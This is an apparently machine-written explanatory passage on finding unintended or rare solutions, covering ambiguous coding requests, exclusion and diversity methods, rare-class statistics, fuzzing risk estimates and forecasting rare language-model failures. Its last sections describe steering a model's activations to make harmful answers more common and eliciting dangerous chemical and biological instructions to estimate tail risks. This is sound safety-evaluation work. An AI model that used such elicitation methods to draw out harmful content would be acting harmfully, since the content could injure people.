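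Richter and Papadakis also tested versions of the MBPP tasks that left out requirements or contradicted themselves. Across all three kinds of change, with ten programs per task, the models agreed on a wrong program for 23% to 55% of tasks, compared with roughly 10% for the original descriptions. On HumanEval, another programming benchmark, unclear descriptions multiplied the rate by 1.07 to 3.67.

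Unclear descriptions made no such difference on LiveCodeBench, which contains harder competition problems. The models already agreed on wrong programs for 18% to 32% of the original tasks. Richter and Papadakis attribute this partly to the problems' difficulty, so a shared mistake does not necessarily come from an unclear request.

Some of the programs counted as wrong are reasonable responses to the altered descriptions, because Richter and Papadakis judge every program by the tests for the original task, even when the new description allows another reading. These programs are unintended solutions, but not necessarily poor ones. The ambiguities were also artificial, and real requests may be unclear in other ways.

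Disagreement between sampled programs is still a useful sign that a description is unclear. On average, programs sampled from unclear descriptions were 2.79 times as inconsistent as those sampled from the original descriptions. A tool that finds conflicting programs therefore has good reason to ask a clarifying question, though matching programs are a much weaker reason not to ask one.

Asking questions can leave a mistake in place, as happened in a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini. Whenever its programs differed, the model asked a question and another language model that knew the intended program answered it, until all the programs agreed. For the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the share of correct results rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original descriptions. The share of tasks on which all the programs agreed on a wrong answer also rose, from 23.0% before any questions to 48.7%.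 The questions concerned only differences between the sampled programs, so they might not reveal an error that all the programs shared.

Taking more samples reduces the chance of missing an alternative that the model sometimes produces, but it cannot reveal one that the model never produces. If a model always answers Lahiri's request to remove duplicates by keeping one copy of each number, the runs will all agree even though the request is ambiguous, and a user who meant the other reading will get the wrong program every time.

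## Excluding known solutions to find others

If every run returns the same solution, a researcher can forbid that solution and search again. A model that always answered Lahiri's request in the same way would then have to find another reading or fail. **Exclusion** usually follows four steps:

1. Run the search and record the solution.
2. Describe the class that the solution belongs to.
3. Forbid that class, or lower the score of anything that resembles it.
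4. Search again, and continue until the new solutions are too poor to be useful or nothing new appears.

How the researcher defines the excluded class can determine whether the search ever finds the intended solution. The earlier search for an ascending version of [2,1,1] tries the shortest lists first, and takes lists of equal length in numerical order. If the researcher excludes one list at a time, the search returns the empty list, [1], [2], [3] and so on, and reaches the intended [1,1,2] on the twelfth run. If the researcher excludes every list of the same length as the last one, the search returns the empty list, [1], [1,1] and [1,1,1], and then finds nothing more, because excluding the class of [1,1,1] also excludes [1,1,2].

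### Blocking exact solutions

To get a different answer from a SAT solver, the user adds a **blocking clause**, a rule that at least one variable must change. If the solver returns 0011 for four variables, where 1 means true, the clause is

x₁ or x₂ or (not x₃) or (not x₄).

Of the 16 combinations of values, only 0011 violates this clause. The user adds one clause for each solution found. Once the solver proves that no combination satisfies the original rules and all the blocking clauses, the list of solutions is complete.

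Optimisation software uses an equivalent inequality, called a no-good cut, for problems with yes-or-no variables. For the same solution it is

x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃) + (1 − x₄) ≥ 1.

Pyomo's *Generating Alternative (Near-)Optimal Solutions*, the manual for part of a Python optimisation library, lists a function that finds alternative optimal solutions with these cuts.

A clause that covers every variable removes only one solution, and the next solution may differ from it in a way that has no effect. Of the 100-bit programs in the dispute about schemers, 2⁸⁰ followed the same 20-bit rule, and a solver that blocked whole programs could return all of them before any other program. A clause covering only those 20 bits would remove them all, but the user would have to know which bits they are. The user could instead block behaviour by requiring the next program to give a different output from the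 earlier ones on at least one chosen input.

### Different plans at nearly the same cost

Planners developed a form of exclusion because their models leave out some of what people care about. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, note that many plans can score almost equally well in a model but require very different decisions, and that some of these plans may be much better on matters the model omits. Their hop, skip and jump method looks for a few such plans, and they illustrated it with a land-use problem.

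*Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)* (2019) sets out the method as used in energy planning. The planner finds the cheapest plan, allows the cost to rise by a chosen margin, and then asks for the plan that makes the least use of whatever earlier plans used. With a single cost to limit, the problem is

minimise Σ xₖ over all k in K, subject to f(x) ≤ (1 + ε)f\* and x in X.

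Here K is the set of decision variables that were above zero in earlier solutions, f(x) is the cost of plan x, f\* is the lowest possible cost, ε is the margin, and X is the set of plans that meet the original requirements. The planner stops when the decisions no longer change significantly.

Suppose a region needs 100 units of electricity. Wind costs 10 per unit, solar 10.5 and nuclear 10.8, and the planner accepts any plan within 5% of the lowest cost.

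| What the search minimises | Wind | Solar | Nuclear | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Wind | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,050 |
| Wind and solar together | 37.5 | 0 | 62.5 | 1,050 |

A fourth search would minimise the total of all three sources. That total is always 100, so the method cannot reduce it and stops. It never returns a plan with equal shares of the three, even though such a plan would cost only 1,043.

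Because this problem is linear, any weighted average of acceptable plans is also acceptable. The three plans in the table are the corners of a triangle that contains every acceptable plan. In real energy models, the set of acceptable plans has many more corners. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) searches for them systematically in systems for importing fuels made with electricity. It accepts designs within 10% of the lowest cost for each import route. The solver repeatedly minimises weighted sums of five capacities: solar panels, wind turbines, batteries, hydrogen storage and the electrolysers that make hydrogen. This produced a large set of acceptable designs that differed in structure.

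A full description of the acceptable plans also shows what they have in common. In the example, wind and solar together must supply at least 37.5 units, because more nuclear power would exceed the budget. *Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* (2023) looks for such conditions, for example a minimum capacity that every near-optimal plan needs. These conditions depend on the margin. The region needs at least 20 units of wind at a margin of 4%, but none at 5%. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023) uses a margin of 5%, half that of the fuel-import study, so the two studies might identify different technologies as essential even for the same system.

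Energy planners also have to choose which differences between plans count. According to *ORACLE* (2025), energy planning models typically have far more than 100,000 variables and can take minutes to hours to solve. Planners may therefore explore only design decisions, such as how much hydropower to install, and ignore how the plants run from hour to hour. Two plans that differ only in hourly operation then belong to the same class.

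The method also works with yes-or-no decisions. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) applies it to choosing which power-grid lines to connect. The new objective counts the lines reused from the previous solution, which steers the solver towards layouts that use other lines. Unlike a no-good cut, which any single change satisfies, this objective favours changing as many of those lines as the budget allows.

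### Forbidding the technique a language model just used

*Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced **denial prompting**, which applies exclusion to language models. GPT-4 solves a programming problem, then lists the techniques in its solution, such as a "for" loop or recursion (a function that calls itself). The computer picks one of these at random and asks for another solution that doesn't use it. This repeats for up to five rounds, with all earlier bans still in place.

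The researchers applied this to 199 problems from the easiest level of Codeforces, a programming competition site. They then tested GPT-4 and other models on the resulting lists of bans, and compared the techniques the models used with those in 30 correct human solutions to each problem. The table shows GPT-4's results.

| Bans | Programs that obeyed every ban | Programs that obeyed every ban and passed the tests | Techniques absent from the human solutions |
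|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16.2% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 75.4% | 8.1% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 3.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 33.0% | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| 4 | 26.1% | 0% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 14.4% | 0% | 15.3% |

With five bans, about 86% of GPT-4's programs used at least one banned technique. If GPT-4 had a 70% chance of obeying each ban, independently of the others, the share of programs obeying every ban would be 70%, 49%, 34%, 24% and 17% for one to five bans, which is close to the observed figures. So the later bans were probably no harder to obey than the first, and more programs failed because there were more bans to break.

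A banned technique can also reappear in a form that the ban does not cover. For example, a model instructed not to use a "for" loop can comply by writing a "while" loop that does the same counting, which leaves its method unchanged.

The last column includes programs that failed, so it does not show that bans push the model towards unusual solutions that work. No program written under four or five bans both obeyed them and passed the tests, so the new techniques in those rounds produced no usable alternatives. Denial prompting also does not check that a problem can still be solved under its bans.

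These results come from GPT-4 in late 2023 and early 2024. *CreativityPrism* (2025) reuses the same problems and scoring as part of a broader evaluation of language models. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes the procedure stricter by adding a new ban only after a model has solved the problem under all the earlier ones. It checks each solution by running the program and asking a language model whether the program obeys the bans. The process ends when the model fails several times in a row, for example three. The resulting problems are difficult even for recent models, and Gemini 3 Pro solved fewer than 60% of them at the first attempt.

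Wang and colleagues also measured how much each solution differed from one written without bans, by comparing the two programs' text and embeddings. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models solved more problems, but their solutions differed no more from the unrestricted ones, and sometimes less. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models fit common patterns more closely, so their answers are more standardised. These comparisons cannot be used to establish whether two programs use different methods, because thoroughly rewriting the same algorithm can also change the text and the embedding.

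### Pushing neural networks apart

A trained network has no list of techniques to ban, so researchers add a penalty for resembling earlier networks. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (Chak and Anderson, 2026) addresses a common practice in biology, where a researcher trains a network to predict a disease, looks at which genes it relies on, and concludes that those genes matter. This conclusion is unsafe if an equally accurate network could rely on other genes.

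Their method trains a new network with parameters θ by minimising

L(θ) + α Σ 1/(1 + δ(θᵢ, θ)).

L is the ordinary training loss, and the sum runs over the earlier networks θᵢ. The function δ measures how differently two networks use their inputs, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An earlier network adds α to the loss if δ is 0, and α/10 if δ is 9. The new network then joins the list, and the process repeats.

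Chak and Anderson tested the method on METABRIC, a dataset of gene activity in breast tumours. They ranked the genes in each network by the size of their input weights and penalised a new network if its top 25 genes included any of an earlier network's top 25. They trained three networks with the penalty and ten without it for comparison.

| | Ten ordinary networks | Penalised network 1 | Penalised network 2 | Penalised network 3 |
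|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 77.5% to 83.6% | 82.2% | 78.2% | 80.6% |
| Sparsity loss (lower is better) | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 2.06 |

No two of the three penalised networks shared any of their top 25 genes, so together they had 75 different top genes, the most possible. The ten ordinary networks had only 65 between them, and nine genes were in the top 25 of all ten. Any three ordinary networks could therefore have had at most 57 different top genes. Of the 75 genes from the penalised networks, 49 were not in the top 25 of any ordinary network.

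The other 26 genes in the new lists also appeared in those of the ten ordinary networks, although the paper's conclusion describes the new lists as entirely different. The third network is also a doubtful alternative. Its accuracy was normal, but its sparsity loss, the training term that limits how many genes a network relies on, was about seven times the usual value, which Chak and Anderson call arguably unacceptable. Excluding that network leaves two networks and 50 genes.

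Some of the new genes may also be substitutes for the excluded ones rather than part of a different solution. Genes are often active together, so a network that cannot use one gene could use another that carries nearly the same information. The gene lists would then differ completely even if both networks were detecting the same biological process. Chak and Anderson did not test for this.

The experiment is still good evidence against the claim that an accurate network needs a particular gene, since one counterexample refutes it. It is much weaker evidence about which genes training usually selects, because the penalised networks minimised a different objective. All ten ordinary networks shared nine genes, which suggests that training without the penalty is strongly biased towards certain genes.

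### Searching for a varied set at once

Exclusion finds alternatives one after another, while other methods keep a collection of solutions and try to make it varied. **Novelty search**, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed for evolutionary algorithms, drops the original objective and scores each candidate by how far its behaviour is from behaviours already seen. A candidate stops scoring well once others like it have accumulated, so the search keeps moving to new behaviours. It may also collect many strange, useless solutions.

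Quality-diversity search, which Hagg and colleagues used to produce varied shapes, keeps the best solution of each kind. In its best-known version, **MAP-Elites**, each kind is a cell in a grid with one axis for each feature the researcher chose. The program picks a stored solution at random, alters a copy and measures the copy's features and score. It stores the copy if the matching cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

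Suppose MAP-Elites looks for fast programs whose output for [3,1,2] is ascending, with one cell for each output length from 0 to 3. The length-0 cell will soon hold a program that returns the empty list, so a researcher would discover this unintended solution without having to anticipate it. But the length-3 cell may come to hold a program that always returns [1,1,1], because that is faster than sorting. MAP-Elites would then discard any sorting program it had found. A second feature, the number of input values that appear in the output, would separate these two programs, but one that always returns [1,2,3] could still replace the sorting program.

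### Networks trained to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train several classifiers together and then use a few labels to choose one. In their example, every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can label every photograph correctly from either the animal or the background, so the photographs provide no basis for preferring one to the other.

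Their network has a shared body and several outputs, or "heads", each of which makes its own prediction. Every head must classify the labelled photographs correctly. The heads must also make different predictions on a second, unlabelled set of photographs that includes new combinations, such as cows on sand.

Lee and colleagues minimise the mutual information between the heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. If the four combinations of animal and background are equally common, the mutual information between a head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background is 0. For two identical heads that each answer "cow" half the time, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. It is also 0.69 if one head reverses all the other's answers, which simply rewarding disagreement would allow.

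Next, the program finds the unlabelled photographs on which the heads disagree most. A person labels a few of them, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right. One photograph of a cow on sand may be enough to choose between the animal head and the background head. Choosing from a short list of trained classifiers takes far fewer labelled examples than training a new one.

Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds, training on images that showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. They report accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. Their method scored 82.4% with two heads, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently. Using the same kind of labelling to choose the better of the two independent networks raised the score only to 36.0%, since labels are of little use if none of the candidates has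 learned to classify images by the bird.

On this task, the method did better with four labels from the new pictures than two network-retraining methods did with 128. It did less well on a collection of celebrity photographs in which the misleading pattern had some exceptions. There it scored 55.0% on the hardest group, while the best of three competing methods scored 81.1% when the researchers could adjust its settings using labels that identified the groups. Without those labels, the competing method scored 40.6%.

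The approach fails if the unlabelled pictures also show cows only on grass and camels only on sand, because two accurate heads would then agree on every picture and the program would have no disagreements to show a person.

### Using different parts of the image

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train models to respond to different parts of an image. For each image, they calculate how much a small change to each pixel would change a model's output. These values form the model's input gradient. The penalty for a pair of models is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

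The researchers tested this on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, any one of the four pictures was enough to predict the label, but in each of four tests, only one of them was. Each figure below is the accuracy of the best model for that test, and 50% is no better than guessing.

| Training method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
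|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Gradient penalty only, 1,024 models | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| Gradient penalty and natural-image constraint, 8 models | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| The same 8 models after further training | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Training on labelled images of the tested kind | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

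Models trained in the ordinary way used a few pixels of the digit and ignored everything else. With only the gradient penalty, each model could rely on different isolated pixels, so it took a very large number of models before any used the other pictures. The models that relied on different pixels differed by the chosen measure, but not in a way anyone would care about.

Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which discourages a model from responding to changes that do not occur in natural images, such as a change to a single pixel. Estimating which changes are natural requires a collection of unlabelled images. With both penalties, eight models were enough to find all four pictures. For the further training, the researchers dropped both penalties and gave each model only the parts of the image on which it relied most.

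They also used the method on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from hospitals that supplied no training data. They retrained only the final classifier of an already trained network. With ordinary training, different random seeds made almost no difference, and accuracy at the test hospital stayed around 68.4%. The gradient penalty produced a much wider range of classifiers, some better and some worse. When they added the natural-image constraint, the best of 12 classifiers averaged 81.6%.

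The better classifiers therefore existed, but repeated ordinary training of that final part would almost never have found one, so a developer who wants one has to force the search towards it. For the same reason, finding the worse classifiers is little evidence of how likely ordinary training is to produce a bad one. Penalising the usual solutions also changes how often the others appear, so the share of penalised runs that find a particular classifier does not estimate the share of ordinary runs that would find it.

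Someone must also pick out the good classifiers. The 81.6% figure assumes a perfect choice, and accuracy on images from the training hospitals did not indicate which classifiers would do well at other hospitals. A few labels from the new hospital would probably solve this. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, the classifiers' accuracy on them had a 99.87% correlation with their accuracy on the test set. Lee and colleagues' method reached 90.4% on the same benchmark, but the results are hard to compare because Teney and colleagues kept most of their network fixed.

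### Random sampling as a comparison

A complicated method for finding varied solutions should do better than a simple one. *Illuminating the Diversity-Fitness Trade-Off in Black-Box Optimization* (Santoni, Raponi and colleagues, 2024) compared several search algorithms with uniform random sampling, which picks points evenly at random without using earlier results. The tests used 24 standard mathematical functions with 2, 5 or 10 variables, each variable ranging from −5 to 5. The goal was to find five points that were at least a given distance apart and had the lowest possible average function value.

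None of the algorithms was designed for this exact task, so the researchers recorded up to 10,000 points that each algorithm tried and used a separate program to select the best five. The algorithms included CMA-ES, a well-known method that looks for a single best point, and three that look for several good regions at once.

With two variables and 10,000 points, random sampling did about as well as the other methods unless the five points could be very close together. The abstract's claim that random sampling was "hardly ever outperformed" is less true with ten variables, where the algorithms that look for several good regions often did better over at least half the range of required distances. With 1,000 points and a required distance of 3, these algorithms and CMA-ES beat random sampling on every function.

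Random sampling was ahead when solutions had to be at least 15 apart. Two random points in this ten-variable space are typically about 13 apart, so a random sample contains many widely separated points. The other algorithms concentrate on promising regions, and CMA-ES had tried five points at least 15 apart on only one of the 24 functions.

Random sampling works here because every point is a valid answer, even if a poor one. It would fail where acceptable solutions are extremely rare. Scherlis and Belrose estimated, for example, that random weights almost never land near a trained network, so the practical comparison for neural networks is repeated ordinary training, which Chak and Anderson included. The test by Santoni and colleagues also measured distance between parameters rather than differences in behaviour.

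### When nothing new appears

A SAT solver can prove that no solutions remain, but most of the other methods just stop finding them, even if some remain. For example, on nearly every function, the CMA-ES record did not contain five widely separated points, although random sampling found five.

Chak and Anderson interpret a decline in performance as a sign that the search has found most of the feasible solutions, and they suggest that the speed of the decline might measure underspecification. The collages are a reason for caution about this inference. They were known to offer four ways to predict the label, but with eight models and only the gradient penalty, the best accuracy on the house-number and vehicle tests was barely above 50%. A researcher who did not know how the collages were made could have concluded that only the digit was useful. Adding the natural-image constraint, with the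 same number of models, revealed the others.

Wang and colleagues found that allowing a language model to reason at length before answering significantly improved its results on problems with bans. A model that fails three times under a set of bans may succeed with more time to think, so its failure does not show that the bans have ruled out every solution.

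## What a limited number of runs can show

If the runs are independent and the search does not change between them, a few short calculations show how common any solutions they missed could be. For example, the 1,000 sorting programs fall into nine classes when grouped by their outputs on three lists. The largest class contains 940 programs, two classes contain two programs each, and four contain one each.

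### A class that never appeared

Suppose a researcher is worried about one particular kind of faulty program, and none of the 1,000 programs is of that kind. If the search returns it with probability p, the chance that one run misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 1,000 runs, p is 0.299%. A class more common than this would appear in over 95% of such experiments, so the 95% upper bound on the probability of a class that never appeared is about 0.3%.

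| Runs in which the class never appeared | 95% upper bound on its probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, and none reliably learned to distinguish one sentence implying another from the two sharing words. Up to 3% of runs could still produce a copy that does. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, so any behaviour that none of them showed could still appear in up to 26% of runs. For a developer who trains only one large model, the upper bound is 95%.

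The same formula gives the number of runs needed to find a class of known rarity. To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 class at least once, a researcher needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 runs, or about 30,000. With 1,000 runs, the chance is only 9.5%.

The bound applies to one class chosen before looking at the results. If the researcher wants 95% confidence about 20 absent classes at once, the bound for each rises to about 0.6%. Seeing a class once also gives only a rough idea of how common it is, since one appearance in 1,000 runs is compatible with any probability from about 0.003% to 0.56%.

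### The total probability of everything unseen

Researchers cannot anticipate every class of solution, so they also want to know the **missing mass**, the total probability of all classes that have not yet appeared. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate it from their wartime work on the Enigma cipher.

Suppose we set aside one of the 1,000 runs and check whether its class appears among the other 999. It will be absent only if that class appeared exactly once in the full sample. Repeating this for every run gives four runs whose class appears in no other run, so the **Good-Turing estimate** of the missing mass is 4/1,000, or 0.4%.

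If class i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of classes that appear exactly once in n runs is Σ npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 runs. This holds for any number of classes and any probabilities.

The upper bound of 0.3% applies to a single class, while the estimate of 0.4% is for the missing mass, which covers all the unseen classes together, so the two figures are consistent. The estimate is rough because it depends on only four runs. If the expected number of classes seen once were nine, four or fewer would still occur about 5% of the time, so the missing mass could easily be twice the estimate.

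The missing-mass estimate also covers only differences that the grouping can detect. It leaves out the 30 programs that deleted repeated numbers but were grouped with the correct ones, even though these make up 3% of the runs, over seven times the estimate.

### The number of unseen classes

The **Chao1** estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, uses the number of classes seen once, f₁, and the number seen twice, f₂, to estimate the number never seen, f₀. For a rare class, the number of appearances approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean μᵢ = npᵢ. The expected values are then

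f₀ = Σ e^(−μᵢ), f₁ = Σ μᵢe^(−μᵢ) and 2f₂ = Σ μᵢ²e^(−μᵢ).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the middle sum is at most the product of the other two, so f₁² ≤ 2f₀f₂. Rearranging gives

f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂).

For the sorting programs, this gives 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 unseen classes, or 13 in total. The formula is unreliable when f₂ is small and fails when f₂ is zero. A bias-corrected version, f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), gives two unseen classes, or 11 in total.

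Both figures estimate a minimum, which is close to the true number only if the rare classes are about equally common. For example, if eleven classes each had a probability of 0.1%, on average about four would be unseen, four seen once and two seen twice, as in the table.

But the same table could arise from thousands of classes. Suppose the two classes seen twice each have a probability of 0.2%, and another 0.4% is spread evenly over 5,000 other classes. About four of the 1,000 runs would then come from those 5,000, almost certainly all from different classes. If the 5,000 classes instead had a combined probability of one in a million, the sample would miss all of them 99.9% of the time, so no calculation based on the sample can rule them out.

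An upper limit on the number of classes has to come from information other than the runs. If outputs are restricted to the 20 ascending lists, three test inputs allow at most 20³ = 8,000 classes, however many runs there are. Statisticians often assume that every class has a probability of at least 1/k, so there can be at most k classes. *INSPECTRE* (2018) makes this assumption and explains that, without it, some classes could have a negligible but nonzero probability.

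If each class has a probability of at least 1/k, researchers can estimate the number of classes from fewer than k samples. Gregory and Paul Valiant's 2011 estimator, cited in *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms* (2024), needs a number of samples proportional to k/log k, which they proved to be the best possible. If k is a million, k/log k is about 72,000, before allowing for a constant factor and the accuracy required. Researchers cannot justify their choice of k from the runs themselves.

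It is easier to predict how many new classes the next few runs will reveal. A class is new in a second batch of n runs if it appears in that batch but not in the first, so the expected number of new classes is Σ e^(−μᵢ)(1 − e^(−μᵢ)). Expanding the second factor gives f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − …, where f₃ is the number of classes seen three times. For the sorting programs, if we leave the common classes out of the sum, another 1,000 runs should reveal about 4 − 2 = 2 new classes.

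This method, due to Good and Toulmin, cannot predict far ahead. For another 5,000 runs, the first term is multiplied by 5 and the second by 25, which gives 20 − 50 = −30 new classes. *INSPECTRE* notes that the estimator needs about half as many samples as the total it predicts for, so its predictions can extend only to about twice the current number of runs.

### Setting the common class aside

Discarding the 940 correct programs and studying only the other 60 makes the rare classes easier to read about but saves no runs. Collecting 1,000 programs from outside the common class would still take about 16,700 runs. Discarding the correct programs also doesn't change the upper bound for a class that never appeared.

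Steering the search away from the common class can save runs. If it removed that class and kept the others, which make up 6% of runs, in the same proportions to each other, each would become about 17 times as common (1/0.06). A class found in 1 in 10,000 runs would then turn up in about 1 in 600, and a 95% chance of finding it would take about 1,800 runs instead of 30,000.

In practice, a ban or penalty usually changes the proportions of the other classes too. Importance sampling, which Scherlis and Belrose used to estimate volumes, can recover the original frequencies if the probability of each solution is known under both searches. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the formula as

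P(A) = average of p(x)/q(x) over the steered runs, counting 0 when x is not in A.

Here A is the class of interest, p(x) is the probability of solution x in the original search, and q(x) is its probability in the steered one. Suppose a language model writes a certain faulty program 0.01% of the time, and a steered version writes it 20% of the time. Each appearance in the steered runs is given a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 1,000 steered runs the program would appear about 200 times, giving an estimate of 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000 = 0.01%, which matches the original model's rate.

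*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. Its method changes the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become more common, samples from the altered model, and corrects the frequencies for the change. This correction is possible because language models assign a probability to every token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. The estimate can still be far too low if the altered model rarely gives the kind of harmful answer that the original model gives most often.

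This correction cannot be applied to the penalised networks of Chak and Anderson or Teney and colleagues, because nobody can calculate the probability that training returns a particular neural network.

Excluding the common class also depends on recognising it reliably. If a filter misses 1% of the 940 correct programs, about 9 of them are left in with the 60 uncommon ones and make up around 14% of the programs treated as uncommon. If each of the nine were counted as a separate new class, the number of classes seen once would rise from 4 to 13, the estimated missing mass from 0.4% to 1.3%, and the Chao1 estimate from 13 classes to about 60.

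### False alarms and selection

Automatic detectors have a similar problem with rare classes. Suppose 0.1% of programs belong to a class, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 programs, it will correctly flag 90 of the 100 in the class and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900. Only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged programs belong to the class.

The flags are still useful for choosing which programs to examine. If a second detector has the same accuracy and its errors are independent of the first's, about 89% of the programs that both flag will belong to the class. Estimating how common the class is from the flags requires knowing the error rates very precisely. The detector flags 1.089% of all programs, so if its false-positive rate were 1.09% instead of 1%, it could flag the same number even if no programs belonged to the class.

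Selection can make a rare class common in use, as when the engineer kept the fastest sorting program. If a class with a probability of 0.1% always scores highest, an engineer who keeps the best of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of keeping one from that class (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the class scored no better than the others, the chance would be 0.1%.

A class of unintended solutions that never appears in 1,000 test runs could still have a probability of 0.3% per run. A new batch of 1,000 would then have a 95% chance of containing at least one such solution. An engineer who plans to keep the best of 1,000 therefore needs to run a much larger test or examine the winning candidate.

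### Searches whose runs depend on each other

All these calculations assume independent runs. Suppose instead that the 1,000 programs came from ten evolutionary runs, each supplying 100 programs descended from the same few ancestors. If a class appeared in none of the programs, the only safe bound is the one for ten runs, so the class could still appear in as many as 26% of evolutionary runs.

Software testers have studied dependent searches in most detail. A **fuzzer** is a program that feeds software a huge number of generated inputs to find ones that crash it. Its operators must decide when to stop, often without having found a crash. Marcel Böhme's framework *STADS* (2018) treats each input as a sample and each part of the program it reaches as a species. An unseen bug would be a new species, so the chance that the next input reveals one, called the **residual risk**, is no greater than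 the chance that it reveals anything new. In one example, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of revealing anything new was 7 in a million after 12 hours of fuzzing and 0.8 in a million after 24.

However, one input usually reaches many parts of a program, and these parts depend on each other. The first input to enter a rarely used section may reach hundreds of new parts at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an imaginary example in which the hundredth input does this and raises the number of parts seen once from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate becomes 1,021/100, or about 10, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one part seen only once. There are three of these, so the estimate is 3/100, or 3%.

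They compared the two estimates on eight real programs, running the fuzzer 20 times on each program for 24 hours each time. To check each estimate, they then ran the same number of inputs again and counted those that reached new code. In one run on Freetype2, a program for drawing fonts, 59 inputs accounted for the 425 parts of the code that had been reached only once after 24 hours. In the second batch, 58 inputs reached new code.

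The new estimate's median absolute error was about a fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's. The reduction in error ranged from 98% for the database program SQLite to 5% for the image library Libpng. On four programs with known bugs, the new estimate was also 10 to 100 times more accurate at estimating the chance of finding a bug. The Good-Turing estimate was too high, so a tester relying on it would mostly have wasted time by continuing to fuzz.

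Many fuzzers also adapt as they run. Greybox fuzzers, for example, keep inputs that reach new code and alter them to create more. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) use the term **adaptive bias** for the resulting problem, in which the probability of discovering a particular error increases over time. The ordinary Good-Turing estimate gives equal weight to old runs, from when the error was harder to reach, so it can be too low. Testers may then stop too early, which is more dangerous than wasting time.

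They proposed two kinds of correction. One counts the parts seen exactly once since the fuzzer last stored new inputs. The other, which did best in their experiments, makes a separate estimate for each stored input and weights it by the chance that the fuzzer will use that input next. A stored input that the fuzzer has not yet altered gets an estimate of 1, because nothing is known about its descendants. Suppose the fuzzer chooses equally between two inputs, one altered 900 times with one part seen once, and the other just added. The combined estimate is 0.5 × 1/900 + 0.5 × 1, or about 50%, although the first input's estimate is only about 0.1%. Lee and Böhme later added their own correction to this method, reducing its error by up to a factor of ten.

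Adaptive bias is likely to matter for other searches that build on earlier results, including evolutionary algorithms and the process of developers adjusting their training method after each model. If such a search has a long record without a particular unintended solution, most of that record may come from a period when the search had little chance of reaching it.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

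A language model may answer billions of requests after release, far more than its developers can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from much smaller tests. For each request, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows a certain behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. These probabilities can show that some requests are more likely than others to cause a failure, even if no failure occurs during the test.

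They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. They calculate a score, −ln(−ln p), for each probability p and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the number of requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts such a line for many distributions. The line means that −ln p falls by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

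| Requests | −ln p for the riskiest request | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

In this invented example, a developer who tested 1,000 requests would have found none that caused the behaviour more than 0.03% of the time, but would predict that a set of 100,000 requests will include one that causes it about one time in seven.

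Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using up to 100,000 generated requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because this takes much less computation than generating many answers. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the result for the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

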